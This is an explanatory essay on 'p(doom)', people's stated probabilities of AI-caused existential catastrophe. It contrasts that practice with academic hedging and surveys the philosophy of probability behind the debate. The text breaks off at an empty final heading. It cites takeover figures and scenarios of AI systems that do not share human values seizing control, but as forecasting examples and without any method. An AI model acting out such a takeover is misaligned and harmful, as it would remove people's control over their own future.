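# Stated Probabilities and Academic Hedging in Talk about AI Risk

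## The two norms and the words they use

P(doom), which borrows the mathematical notation P(X) for the probability of X, is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other loss from which humanity could never recover. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, often ask one another for this figure and often give it. Many academic researchers decline to give one and prefer to describe the uncertainty in words. No AI has caused such a catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count, and these researchers think a percentage is a guess that looks like a measurement. People who follow different norms can still hold similar opinions of the danger.

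A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1, so p(doom) is a credence. Whether a credence in a one-off event counts as a probability depends on whether one takes probability to be a degree of belief or a frequency. Calibration is agreement between someone's credences and what then happens. For example, about 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single forecast of 10% is consistent with the event happening or not happening. A hedge is a statement of uncertainty in words, or an explicit refusal to give a number. The term is not a criticism here, since a hedge may be the most accurate statement a speaker can make.

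### Where the term came from

The first known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning under uncertainty. Tyler asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that doom sells. He wrote that the end of the world was probably the most repeated wrong prediction of all time. His examples were the Doomsday Clock, which had stood a few minutes from midnight for half a century, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had drawn attention by publishing a probability of 0.5 in *Our Final Century*. Neither example was about AI in particular, and the term was narrowed to AI later.

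For years the term was shorthand, and partly a joke, among rationalists and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who share a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, began to warn the public about AI. By September 2026 it had reached people with no connection to the field. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described an online panic among readers who had just learned that AI researchers routinely exchange estimates of the probability of human extinction.

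### One man's several numbers

Newspapers and websites now publish tables of p(doom) values that give one figure per person. The case of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who formerly ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, shows the problem with these tables most clearly. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) In April 2023 he published several answers to the question of how likely a really bad outcome was. In his list, "powerful AI" means AI that could make human labor obsolete.

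| Outcome | Christiano's probability | How it breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% for systems that humans build; 7% for smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

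The rows overlap, so a reader cannot add them up. He used "takeover" to mean a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values or care much about helping people. In about half of his takeover cases, most humans survive for at least the first ten years. He used "most humans die" to mean that more than half of humanity dies, which need not mean extinction.

Compilers differ on which of these figures is his p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risk, lists it simply as 46%, while other public lists have 50%. On the podcast *Bankless*, as Futurism reported, he spoke of a "10-20 percent chance of AI takeover" with many or most humans dead. The figures differ mostly because he was answering different questions, but a reader who found them in three separate places might conclude that he had changed his mind or was careless.

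Christiano added that, without any new evidence, he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, and said that only the 15% had much to do with his day job. He had drawn up the list largely because people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast, and he did not think the credences added much beyond roughly quantifying his general stance. These qualifications are at least as informative as the percentages, but a one-row entry omits them.

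### Event, time span and condition

Behind the confusion lie three separate gaps in the bare question "What's your p(doom)?"

First, a stated probability of doom can leave the event unclear. Grey and Segerie count human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the phrase "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". In The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, doom means a superintelligence killing all humans in the coming decades. Christiano's answer is somewhere near 46% on the widest of these readings. On the narrowest, it must be below the 11% he gave for a takeover in which most people die soon after, unless he put a good deal of weight on slower killings. He gave no figure for everyone dying. People may also differ on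 what counts as "from AI". If AI speeds up technology in general and some other invention then kills everyone, Christiano would not say that AI did it, but someone else might.

The time span matters just as much. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were a constant 1% per year. The chance over T years would be 1 − 0.99^T, or about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. Two people who agreed on the yearly risk could therefore state figures that far apart. Grey and Segerie note that many experts give no time frame, and when people do give one, it may be a calendar date, the next hundred years or, in Christiano's case, ten years from an event that has no date. The campaign group PauseAI places well-known people's figures on one scale with a single trigger pull in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumps and the yearly risk of a shark attack. Those risks cover periods from a few seconds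 to a year, while several of the people's figures have no stated period.

Event and time can also combine to make two people look further apart than they are. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave about 12% for doom in 2025 and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Set his 12% against Christiano's 46% and the second man looks almost four times as worried. Compare their figures for mass death instead, and it is 9% or more against 20%, with Christiano's category the broader one. For Buterin, at least three quarters of doom is extinction before 2050. For Christiano no more than 43% of it (20 divided by 46) can be the early death of most people. They disagree about what a bad future would look like, and a table with one number for each would never show it. (The clocks still differ, so even this comparison is rough.)

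The third gap is the condition, the "if" in front of the forecast. Many people split the estimate into two parts:

P(doom) = P(powerful AI) × P(doom | powerful AI)

The bar means "given", and the formula assumes that only powerful AI could bring the catastrophe about. Someone who thinks powerful AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, can truthfully give their probability of doom as 10% or 25%, depending on whether the figure assumes that it arrives. Someone who believes today's language models won't lead to powerful AI, but whatever replaces them will be very hard to control, may put the probability of doom near zero by 2030 and high by 2100.

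A second, easily overlooked condition is how much people do to prevent a takeover. Christiano's published figures took those efforts into account. When a reader pressed him on this, he said that with no effort at all, his 15% for takeover by AI that humans build would become something like 50%. If the neglect went on indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first, he expected 80–90%. He also doubted that "no effort" described any coherent world. Someone who says "50% if we do nothing" is arguing for action, while someone who says "50%, all things considered" already assumes that people will act and gives them a 50% chance of failing.

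### Ways of not giving a number

Academic hedging takes several forms, which do not all leave out the same information. Grey and Segerie use most of them, since the body of their chapter contains few probabilities.

One form is the verbal likelihood, such as "unlikely", "plausible" or "a serious possibility". One footnote describes a collapse of civilization with no recovery as possible but of "extremely low probability". That rules out 30%, but leaves open whether the writer means one in a thousand or one in a million, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

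Another is the conditional claim. Grey and Segerie argue that if an AI system causes an existential catastrophe, humanity will have no chance to learn from the mistake. This is close to true by definition, and it stays true whether the chance of the catastrophe is 90% or one in a billion. In much careful academic writing on AI risk, the researcher makes a link between the "if" and the "then" that they can defend, and leaves the likelihood of the "if" to others. Sentences with "could" also leave the likelihood unstated (mass unemployment *could* destabilize economies). Listeners may mistake an argument that something is possible for a claim that it is likely, or may discount it as idle speculation.

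Speakers can also simply admit ignorance. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes a remark by Bengio from 2023: "We don't know how much time we have before it gets really dangerous." This is different from saying 50%, because a person who says 50% about a coin knows a good deal about coins, whereas "we don't know" is a comment on the state of the evidence. Bengio is also making a forecast, since he says only that the timing is unknown and takes for granted that danger is coming.

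A group can also state its concern without giving a probability. The best-known example is the Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023, a single sentence that begins "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, among them Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Because the sentence is about priority, someone with a credence of 90% could sign it, and so could someone with a credence of 1%, since even a 1% chance of extinction is a serious risk. That is surely part of why so many people could agree on it, but it also means a reader cannot infer from a signature what the signatory expects to happen.

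### What each side fears

People who give numbers worry that vague claims cannot be proved wrong. If a researcher calls a catastrophe "a real possibility", the statement is not wrong whether or not the catastrophe happens. Listeners also cannot tell whether two people who both call a risk "serious" agree. A related worry is that caution makes a danger sound smaller than the speaker thinks it is. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that readers anchor on the lowest number in a cautious range. The commenter's example was a 2017 summary by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence at between 1% and 10% over a century. The commenter claimed that more than 80% of specialists at the time privately put the risk above 10%. Outsiders cannot check this claim because it rests on private correspondence.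 The example also weakens the case for numbers, because 80,000 Hours gave a numerical range and, on the commenter's account, still understated the risk.

Some writers give a figure mainly to show their reasoning. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, says he is not confident that his answer is right and wants to lay out every assumption so that others can attack it. This is probably the most defensible use of a p(doom), since a critic who rejects one step can see how that changes the result. But the title gives the probability to three significant figures, compared with Christiano's half of one, and more people will read the title than the disclaimer.

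Critics of stated probabilities fear that a number makes an estimate seem more authoritative than it is. The Spectator calls the practice "pseudo-scientific." A stated probability looks like a laboratory result, but Grey and Segerie acknowledge that there is no standard method for arriving at one. Skeptics also point to incentives. A bookmaker or an insurer who misjudges the odds loses money, while someone who warns of extinction cannot collect on being right and may be asking for funds in the meantime. This removes one of the usual reasons for trusting a stated probability, though it is not evidence that any particular figure is too high.

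The first fear is that speakers may dodge responsibility for what they say, and the second is that listeners may mistake a guess for a finding. The same person can have both fears.

The division between safety researchers, who state probabilities, and academics, who hedge, is only a tendency. Grey and Segerie work at a safety organization and hedged through most of their chapter, but they printed twelve people's p(doom) values in an appendix, with a warning that the values have little in common. Bengio, a university professor, said "we don't know" and put the chance of catastrophe at around 20% in the same remarks. Some safety researchers seldom work out explicit credences about AI because they do not find them useful.

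## Theory: can an event that has never happened have a probability?

If a probability is a degree of belief, then anyone with a definite enough opinion about a catastrophe has a probability for it, even if it has never happened. If a probability is the share of similar cases in which something happens, an unprecedented catastrophe has no probability until someone says which cases are similar. Some economists and philosophers accept that belief comes in degrees but deny that every belief is definite enough to have a number.

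### Belief as a betting price

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the first view in "Truth and Probability" (1926), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently. The American statistician Leonard Savage later built a theory of rational choice on it. Ramsey and de Finetti measured belief with bets. A person's credence in an event is the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone whose price is 40 cents has a credence of 0.40. This definition doesn't depend on past cases, so it applies to a one-off event as easily as to a coin toss.

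The Dutch book argument is the usual reason given for why such prices should obey the rules of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Suppose someone will pay $0.40 for a ticket on catastrophe and $0.70 for a ticket against it. A bookmaker sells that person both tickets for $1.10, and exactly one will pay.

| | If catastrophe | If no catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
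| Ticket on catastrophe, cost $0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Ticket against it, cost $0.70 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

If the two prices had been $0.40 and $0.50, the bookmaker would have bought the pair for $0.90 and collected the dollar, and the person would again have lost 10 cents. Only prices that add up to exactly $1 avoid a sure loss. Similar bets guarantee a loss for anyone whose prices break the other rules, such as the rule that no price may exceed $1. Roughly, the converse also holds, so if the prices obey the rules of probability, no bookmaker can build a Dutch book from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this converse theorem to Lehman and Kemeny, working independently in 1955.

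The argument does not determine how high a credence should be. Prices of 0.01 for a bet on an event and 0.99 for a bet against it are as safe as prices of 0.99 and 0.01. Coherence tests someone's numbers against one another. A forecaster who gives 10% for extinction by 2050 and 5% for extinction by 2100 has made an obvious mistake, since the second period includes the first. Giving only the 10% figure would pass the test but tell people little.

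The threat of losing money is also weaker than it sounds because, as the encyclopedia points out, a person with incoherent prices can refuse to bet, and a careless bookmaker might take the wrong side and give them a sure win. A better reading, which the entry traces to Ramsey, is that the loss reveals an inconsistency: the person in the table values the pair of tickets at $1.10 when they can work out that it is worth $1.

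Even on this reading, the argument needs a premise that connects credences with prices. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls it Ramsey's Thesis and discusses recent attacks on it. Extinction is an awkward case for any such premise because a ticket that pays $1 after everyone is dead is worthless. A person certain of extinction and a person certain of survival should both refuse to pay a cent for it. One can imagine stakes that would keep their value, but the betting price would then be hypothetical, and an observer could no longer measure it.

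### One price or two

De Finetti's bettor has to name one price and be willing to buy or sell at it. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith proposed letting bettors set a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, as currency dealers do, and decline any bet priced in between (Vicig and Seidenfeld, *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, 2011).

Suppose a researcher would pay up to $0.05 for the ticket on catastrophe but wouldn't sell it for less than $0.30. Selling that ticket for $0.30 has the same result as buying the opposite ticket for $0.70. So the most she will spend on the pair is $0.75, and the pair pays $1. A bookmaker would have to pay her at least $1.25 for the same pair. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, even though no single number is her probability. The Dutch book argument therefore doesn't rule out an answer like "somewhere between 5% and 30%, and I can't narrow it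 down".

The theorem yields a single price because one of its premises requires it. Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, identifies this premise as "Complementarity", which says that for any event at any price, a person must find one side of the bet at least as good as the other. He tests it on an urn of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. Each ticket pays $1 if it wins. A very cautious person will pay nothing for a ticket on yellow, since there may be no yellow marbles, and nothing for a ticket on blue, for the same reason. Under Complementarity, these refusals commit her to paying $0.90 for "not yellow" and $0.90 for "not blue". She is also happy to pay $0.60 for "not red". She spends $2.40 in total, but exactly two of the three tickets win whichever marble is drawn, so she gets back $2 and loses $0.40.

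Bradley doesn't recommend that much caution, but he argues that she would never have bought those tickets. She turned down the bet on yellow because she knew too little about it, which is no reason to bet heavily against yellow. He accepts that if someone forced her to take one side of every bet, she would have to obey the probability rules or lose money. But forced choices are a poor guide to belief. If she could trade only at prices of 0 and 1, her choices would make her look certain about everything.

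De Finetti and Savage tried in 1962 to show that a bettor with separate buying and selling prices does worse than one with a single price. Vicig and Seidenfeld retell their example in euros. A seller offers 100 tickets that each pay €100 if some event happens, at prices of €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and another 100 tickets at the same prices that each pay €100 if it doesn't. A bettor with a credence of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. They cost €2,719 and make a profit of €3,581 if the event happens and €981 if it doesn't. A bettor who buys at 0.53 and sells at 0.73 takes only 53 tickets on the event and 27 against it, and makes €90 less in both cases.

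Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the shortsighted rule by which the second bettor is supposed to choose her tickets, and the arithmetic supports them. The 20 tickets she passed over (numbers 54 to 63 on the event and 28 to 37 against it) cost €910 together and pay €1,000 whether or not the event happens. If she considers the tickets together instead of one at a time, she can gain €90 without having any opinion about the event.

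De Finetti also had a practical reason for wanting exact numbers, which is that ranges get wider when multiplied. If a doctor is 80–95% likely to come and 25–40% likely to cure the patient once there, the chance of a visit and a cure is anywhere from 20% to 38%. The same thing happens when someone multiplies a probability range for the arrival of powerful AI by a range for catastrophe given its arrival. Vicig and Seidenfeld concede the point, though one could reply that it is honest to give the wide range.

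He didn't think people have exact numbers in their heads. In an essay of 1931 he admitted that opinions are often very rough, and said that he replaced his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious agent who had no such trouble. He saw a range as an incomplete measurement. Someone who knows only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle can only put limits on its area, but the triangle still has an exact area. The disagreement here is over whether a belief about AI catastrophe also has an exact value. Christiano's admission that his figure drifts from day to day suggests that it doesn't.

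### Which cases to count

In *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (1928), the mathematician Richard von Mises defined the probability of a result as the limit that its relative frequency approaches in an endless series of similar trials. He also required that no gambling system could pick out a subset of the trials with a different limit. On this view, a "probability of death" has meaning for a large group of insured people but not for any one of them. Under the same definition, P(doom) is not an estimate of a probability, because there is no series of trials.

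But every case belongs to many series. An insurer can count accidents among drivers in the same city, drivers of the same age, or drivers with the same car, and each count gives a different rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It does little harm with cars but is worse with political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. The problem is worse still with AI catastrophe. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, maintain that AI catastrophe has no usable reference class.

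The estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has happened k times in n trials as (k + 1)/(n + 2). If we count AI as one more in a line of 1,000 new technologies, none of which has ended civilization, the estimate is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. If we count it as the successor to ten technologies that transformed society, the estimate is 1/12, or about 8%. No technology in either class has ended civilization, yet the estimates differ by a factor of more than 80. The counts of 1,000 and ten are made up, and any other counts would also be arbitrary to some extent. Someone who thinks of AI as the arrival of a more capable species would use a class in which deadly outcomes have been far more common.

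People who treat probability as belief still have to decide which past cases are relevant and how much weight to give each, and two sensible people can decide differently. Their view does let them blend several classes of past cases and call the result their own opinion.

People who hold the frequency view have to explain what to call ordinary uncertainty about single events. In *Probability Is Not Frequentist, Nor Math, Nor Real, Nor Subjective*, the statistician William Briggs recalls a colleague at a conference who insisted that probability applied only to frequencies. Briggs asked what he would call the uncertainty of one-off events, and the colleague had no answer. Even if this uncertainty isn't called probability, people still have to make decisions under it, such as whether to carry an umbrella.

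### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where the odds are measurable, from "uncertainty", where they aren't. Economists still use the distinction. An insurer who knows how often houses burn down faces risk, while the founder of a business unlike any before it faces uncertainty.

John Maynard Keynes made the related point in the same year that evidence has a weight as well as a direction. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). Most people would give heads a 50% chance for a coin that nobody has ever tossed, and also for one that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, but only the second figure has much evidence behind it.

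In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described an experiment to suggest that weight matters for what a person should do. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in a proportion that the bettor doesn't know. There are four bets, all with the same prize.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
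| III | Red or yellow | Somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people choose I over II, and also IV over III. Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. Let r, b and y be a person's credences in the three colors. If they only want the best chance of winning, choosing I over II means r > b. Choosing IV over III means b + y > r + y, and so b > r. No credences satisfy both, so someone who makes these two choices isn't acting on any single set of probabilities.

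A follower of Savage would call this a mistake, and there are reasons not to rely too much on it. Some experiments have found the pattern less often than its reputation suggests. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) explain it as a sensible habit applied in the wrong place. In ordinary life, a person who offers you a bet may know something you don't, so it makes sense to avoid odds that someone else could have rigged.

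But the urn is also a problem for de Finetti's triangle. The encyclopedia reports an argument by the philosopher Katie Steele that if people had exact credences and merely found them hard to identify, some exact credence would explain their choices, and none does. Either these people choose badly, or some of their beliefs have no exact value. In practice, someone who hears a p(doom) of 10% can't tell from the figure whether it is like the known share of red marbles or a guess at the share of blue ones.

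### Alexander's defence, and the reply from weight

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog has a large following among rationalists, makes the best-known recent case for putting numbers on one-off events. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander (2024) first argues that numbers are convenient because they make finer distinctions than words. An expert who says that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050 might use the same phrase about Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy. Whole percentages give her about a hundred grades to choose from, and a space agency would plan differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance. This point about language is hard to dispute, although it assumes that the expert can tell her own 5% from her 25%.

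Alexander then responds to the complaint that a number claims more knowledge than the speaker has. He gives heads a 50% chance for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without saying how. A probability, he says, is meant to describe the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. Similarly, a philosopher of religion and a bored teenager can both answer "I'm not sure" when asked whether God exists, and anyone who wants to know how much thought went into the answer can ask.

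Alexander's most substantial argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. Suppose they put the chance of Joe Biden's impeachment at 17%. Things they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their figures would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Their 17% is therefore more useful than an arbitrary figure such as 38%. Alexander sees no reason not to call it the chance of impeachment, and he suggests that anyone who objects could call it a "shmrobability", meaning something that behaves like a probability in every respect.

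Alexander's argument refutes the claim that numbers for single events are always meaningless, but it helps less with extinction. Samotsvety's 17% is special because of how often the team's other 17% forecasts come true. That is a frequency, and its reference class is the team's own forecasts. Alexander's argument can't settle whether a forecast of human extinction belongs in that class with forecasts of impeachment, which is the reference class problem again. He grants that people should hold AI probabilities more lightly than probabilities about Mars or impeachment. He still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion, and he puts the chance of AI destroying all humans before 2100 at 20%.

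Alexander also defends citing other people's figures. He compares mentioning that Bengio puts the risk at 20% to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. In both cases, the listener learns that an informed person has arguments worth looking up. This seems right, but people who state a p(doom) don't largely agree with one another as climatologists do, so a listener who looks up their arguments will find support for different conclusions.

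The strongest reply to Alexander uses his own example of the three coins. If 50% is the right answer both for a coin one knows well and for a process one knows nothing about, then someone who wants to suspend judgement has no number to express that. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It isn't obvious that there is a right probability for the next object being toothpaste, or that a person who has no figure in mind has made a mistake.

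The rule "when you know nothing, say 50%" also gives different answers depending on how one lists the possibilities. With two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, each gets a half. With three (extinction, survival under the permanent control of AI, and neither), each gets a third, so the chance of catastrophe rises to two thirds although nobody has learned anything. The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose ice stays in a cloud for between one and two hours. Someone who spreads their belief evenly over the times will say there is a 50% chance that it falls out within an hour and a half, but someone who spreads it evenly over the corresponding speeds will say 67%.

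Someone can object here without being a frequentist. *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024), from the podcast *Increments*, answers all five of Alexander's arguments and says it isn't defending frequentism as a philosophy. Alexander has a fair response to the problem of 50%, which is that nobody is totally ignorant about AI. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. The objection therefore damages his starting point more than his conclusion, though it does mean that 50% isn't a neutral default.

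Defenders of single numbers also answer that weight shows up in how far a new toss would move the credence. By Laplace's rule, a single head takes the untested coin from 50% to 67%, but takes the coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses only from 50% to 50.5%. The encyclopedia correctly objects that this still doesn't justify a preference for betting on the tested coin. But a listener can use it to learn about the weight that the number alone leaves out, by asking "What would change your number, and by how much?"

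Alexander is right that one can always ask how well founded a probability is, but people who see p(doom) values in newspaper tables can't ask Christiano or Bengio. Probability theory may not require an explanation of how well founded each figure is, but the person who states the figure could easily add one.

### Does training explain the divide?

Perhaps safety researchers state numbers and academics don't because they learned different ideas of probability. The rationalist half of this explanation is well documented, because the community's teaching texts are public. *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, an introduction on LessWrong, opens with the assumption that a person with credence b will buy a bet for anything up to b and sell it for anything down to b. Its example is a 0.3 credence in being able to drink ten eggnogs without passing out. This is de Finetti's single price, so readers start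 from the premise that Smith and Bradley reject. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* begins with Alice, who thinks something is 20% likely, and Bob, who tells her she just made that number up, an objection its intended readers often hear.

The same community argues about this in public, however. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* criticizes the case for Bayesian reasoning made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. A Bayesian reasoner holds credences and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The post claims that the theorems Yudkowsky relies on generally allow non-Bayesian reasoning to be perfectly correct. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed using explicit probabilities as a roughly literal picture of one's uncertainty, and a commenter asked for methods designed for deep uncertainty instead.

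Standard statistics courses teach other habits. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a given hypothesis is true. P(doom) is the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence, which a p-value does not provide. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and teachers warn students not to say that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Students who absorb this warning learn not to assign probabilities to single cases. One participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on LessWrong, complains that these tools use conditional probabilities in the wrong direction. But statistics also has a large Bayesian school, to which Savage belonged.

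Economists learn both sides. Savage's theory of choice is in their textbooks, and so are Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn.

The explanation fits machine learning worst. The field has a strong Bayesian tradition, including Bayesian networks, Gaussian processes and Thompson sampling, in which a program picks each option at random with the probability it currently assigns to that option being best. Even an ordinary image classifier assigns a probability to each picture, though engineers check its accuracy over thousands of them. A researcher could leave this training comfortable with one-off probabilities or suspicious of any probability that hasn't been checked on a test set. In the LessWrong dialogue, the same participant says that the learning algorithms they find most exciting from the alignment community look "more frequentist than Bayesian", the reverse of the stereotype.

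It is therefore a conjecture that training causes the divide. The texts show what each group teaches, and the example of Briggs's colleague shows that at least one scientist took the frequency view very seriously, but neither explains why a given person answers or declines. People who already like putting numbers on things may seek out LessWrong. An academic may also hedge in a paper because a journal referee would object to an unsupported percentage, then give one on a podcast. Bengio has both hedged and given a number, and his education was the same both times. Separating these explanations would require comparing researchers with the same degree who ended up in different communities, or asking the same people for a number before and after they joined one.

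## Argument: is a stated chance of AI catastrophe falsely precise?

In the summer of 2024, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then his doctoral student, published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say they largely agree with Alexander's defence of probabilities for unique events, but they argue that the estimates people give for extinction from AI have so little basis that governments shouldn't act on them. They allow that this could change, though they don't expect it to.

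### What "falsely precise" can mean

People who call p(doom) falsely precise may be making any of three complaints, and an answer to one often leaves the others standing.

The mildest objection to a stated chance of AI catastrophe is that the figure has too many digits. Robins's 2.76% is open to this objection, and so is a figure of 27%. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* joked in September 2026 that people who say 27% presumably do so "just to be cheeky". Rounding the figure or giving a range solves the problem.

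A more serious complaint is that no method produced the number. "About 10%" is stated to only one significant figure, but it may still be a guess. Talking Points Memo was mostly making this complaint when it said that AI researchers put probabilities on things without a framework for doing so. Rounding doesn't answer the complaint, because the speaker would still have to explain where the 10% came from.

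The number may also be unfit for public policy. A rough personal estimate might be good enough for someone choosing a career but not for a government that wants to ban something. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint, and they base it on the lack of a method for making such estimates. They don't object to academics forecasting AI catastrophe, and they think companies may find the forecasts helpful. They say little about how many digits an estimate has, and rounding wouldn't satisfy them, because the estimates they looked at differ by factors of 100 or more.

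Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can have a credence in a unique event, but they ask why anyone else should rely on it. Some replies answer a different complaint. For example, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, accused them of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology" in the notes to *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024).

### Past cases

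Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a skeptic: count past cases, derive the figure from a model, or ask the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

They think we can't estimate the chance of human extinction from AI by counting past cases, because such an event has no usable reference class. They concede that it differs from wars and treaties only in degree, but they think we can learn nothing from comparisons such as animal extinctions about the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

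Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, gave the fullest reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that many of the most serious risks have no clear reference class. She cites James Acton, who compared forecasting nuclear war today with forecasting an American presidential election using only the elections held before 1804. Acton still thought forecasting nuclear war was worth trying, partly because it makes people ask how a particular event, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the risk.

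Her best evidence is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Al Jazeera published an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" on 9 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. A running estimate was more useful here than contradictory commentary. But forecasters had many past invasions to draw on, and the answer was known within three months, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the example without changing their argument about extinction.

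Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a way to use past cases. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project, AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. Harford thinks we might learn something about the larger disasters from the smaller ones, which we can observe. This approach works if large disasters are scaled-up versions of small ones. However, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that humanity would have to get the goals of a transformative AI right on the first critical try. If they are right, years of small accidents might be a poor guide to the chance of a takeover.

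### Models

Narayanan and Kapoor use a Sherlock Holmes story to show how much a forecaster must know before a model yields a probability. In "The Adventure of the Six Napoleons", Holmes says the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, so only the jewel's location is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that scientists know enough about asteroids to give a probability, because physics connects the many small impacts with the rare large ones.

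People can have a good model of an event that has never happened. In 1942, before any atomic explosion had occurred, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that one might ignite the atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts that Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others used physics to calculate that the reactions could not release energy faster than the air would dissipate it.

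Nobody has equations like these for an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to estimate how much computing power an AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. They find the assumption weak, and the estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the AI. Other forecasters split the catastrophe into steps and multiply the chances, as Robins did, but they still use judgement to estimate the chance of each step.

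There are also degrees of quality between a sound method and no method. In an academic exchange quoted in the comments on *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, researchers who had reviewed the existing methods accepted a critic's point that the more rigorous ones are less accessible, but maintained that their field could easily improve in both rigor and accessibility. They were less critical than Narayanan and Kapoor, but they hardly endorsed current practice.

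### Judgement

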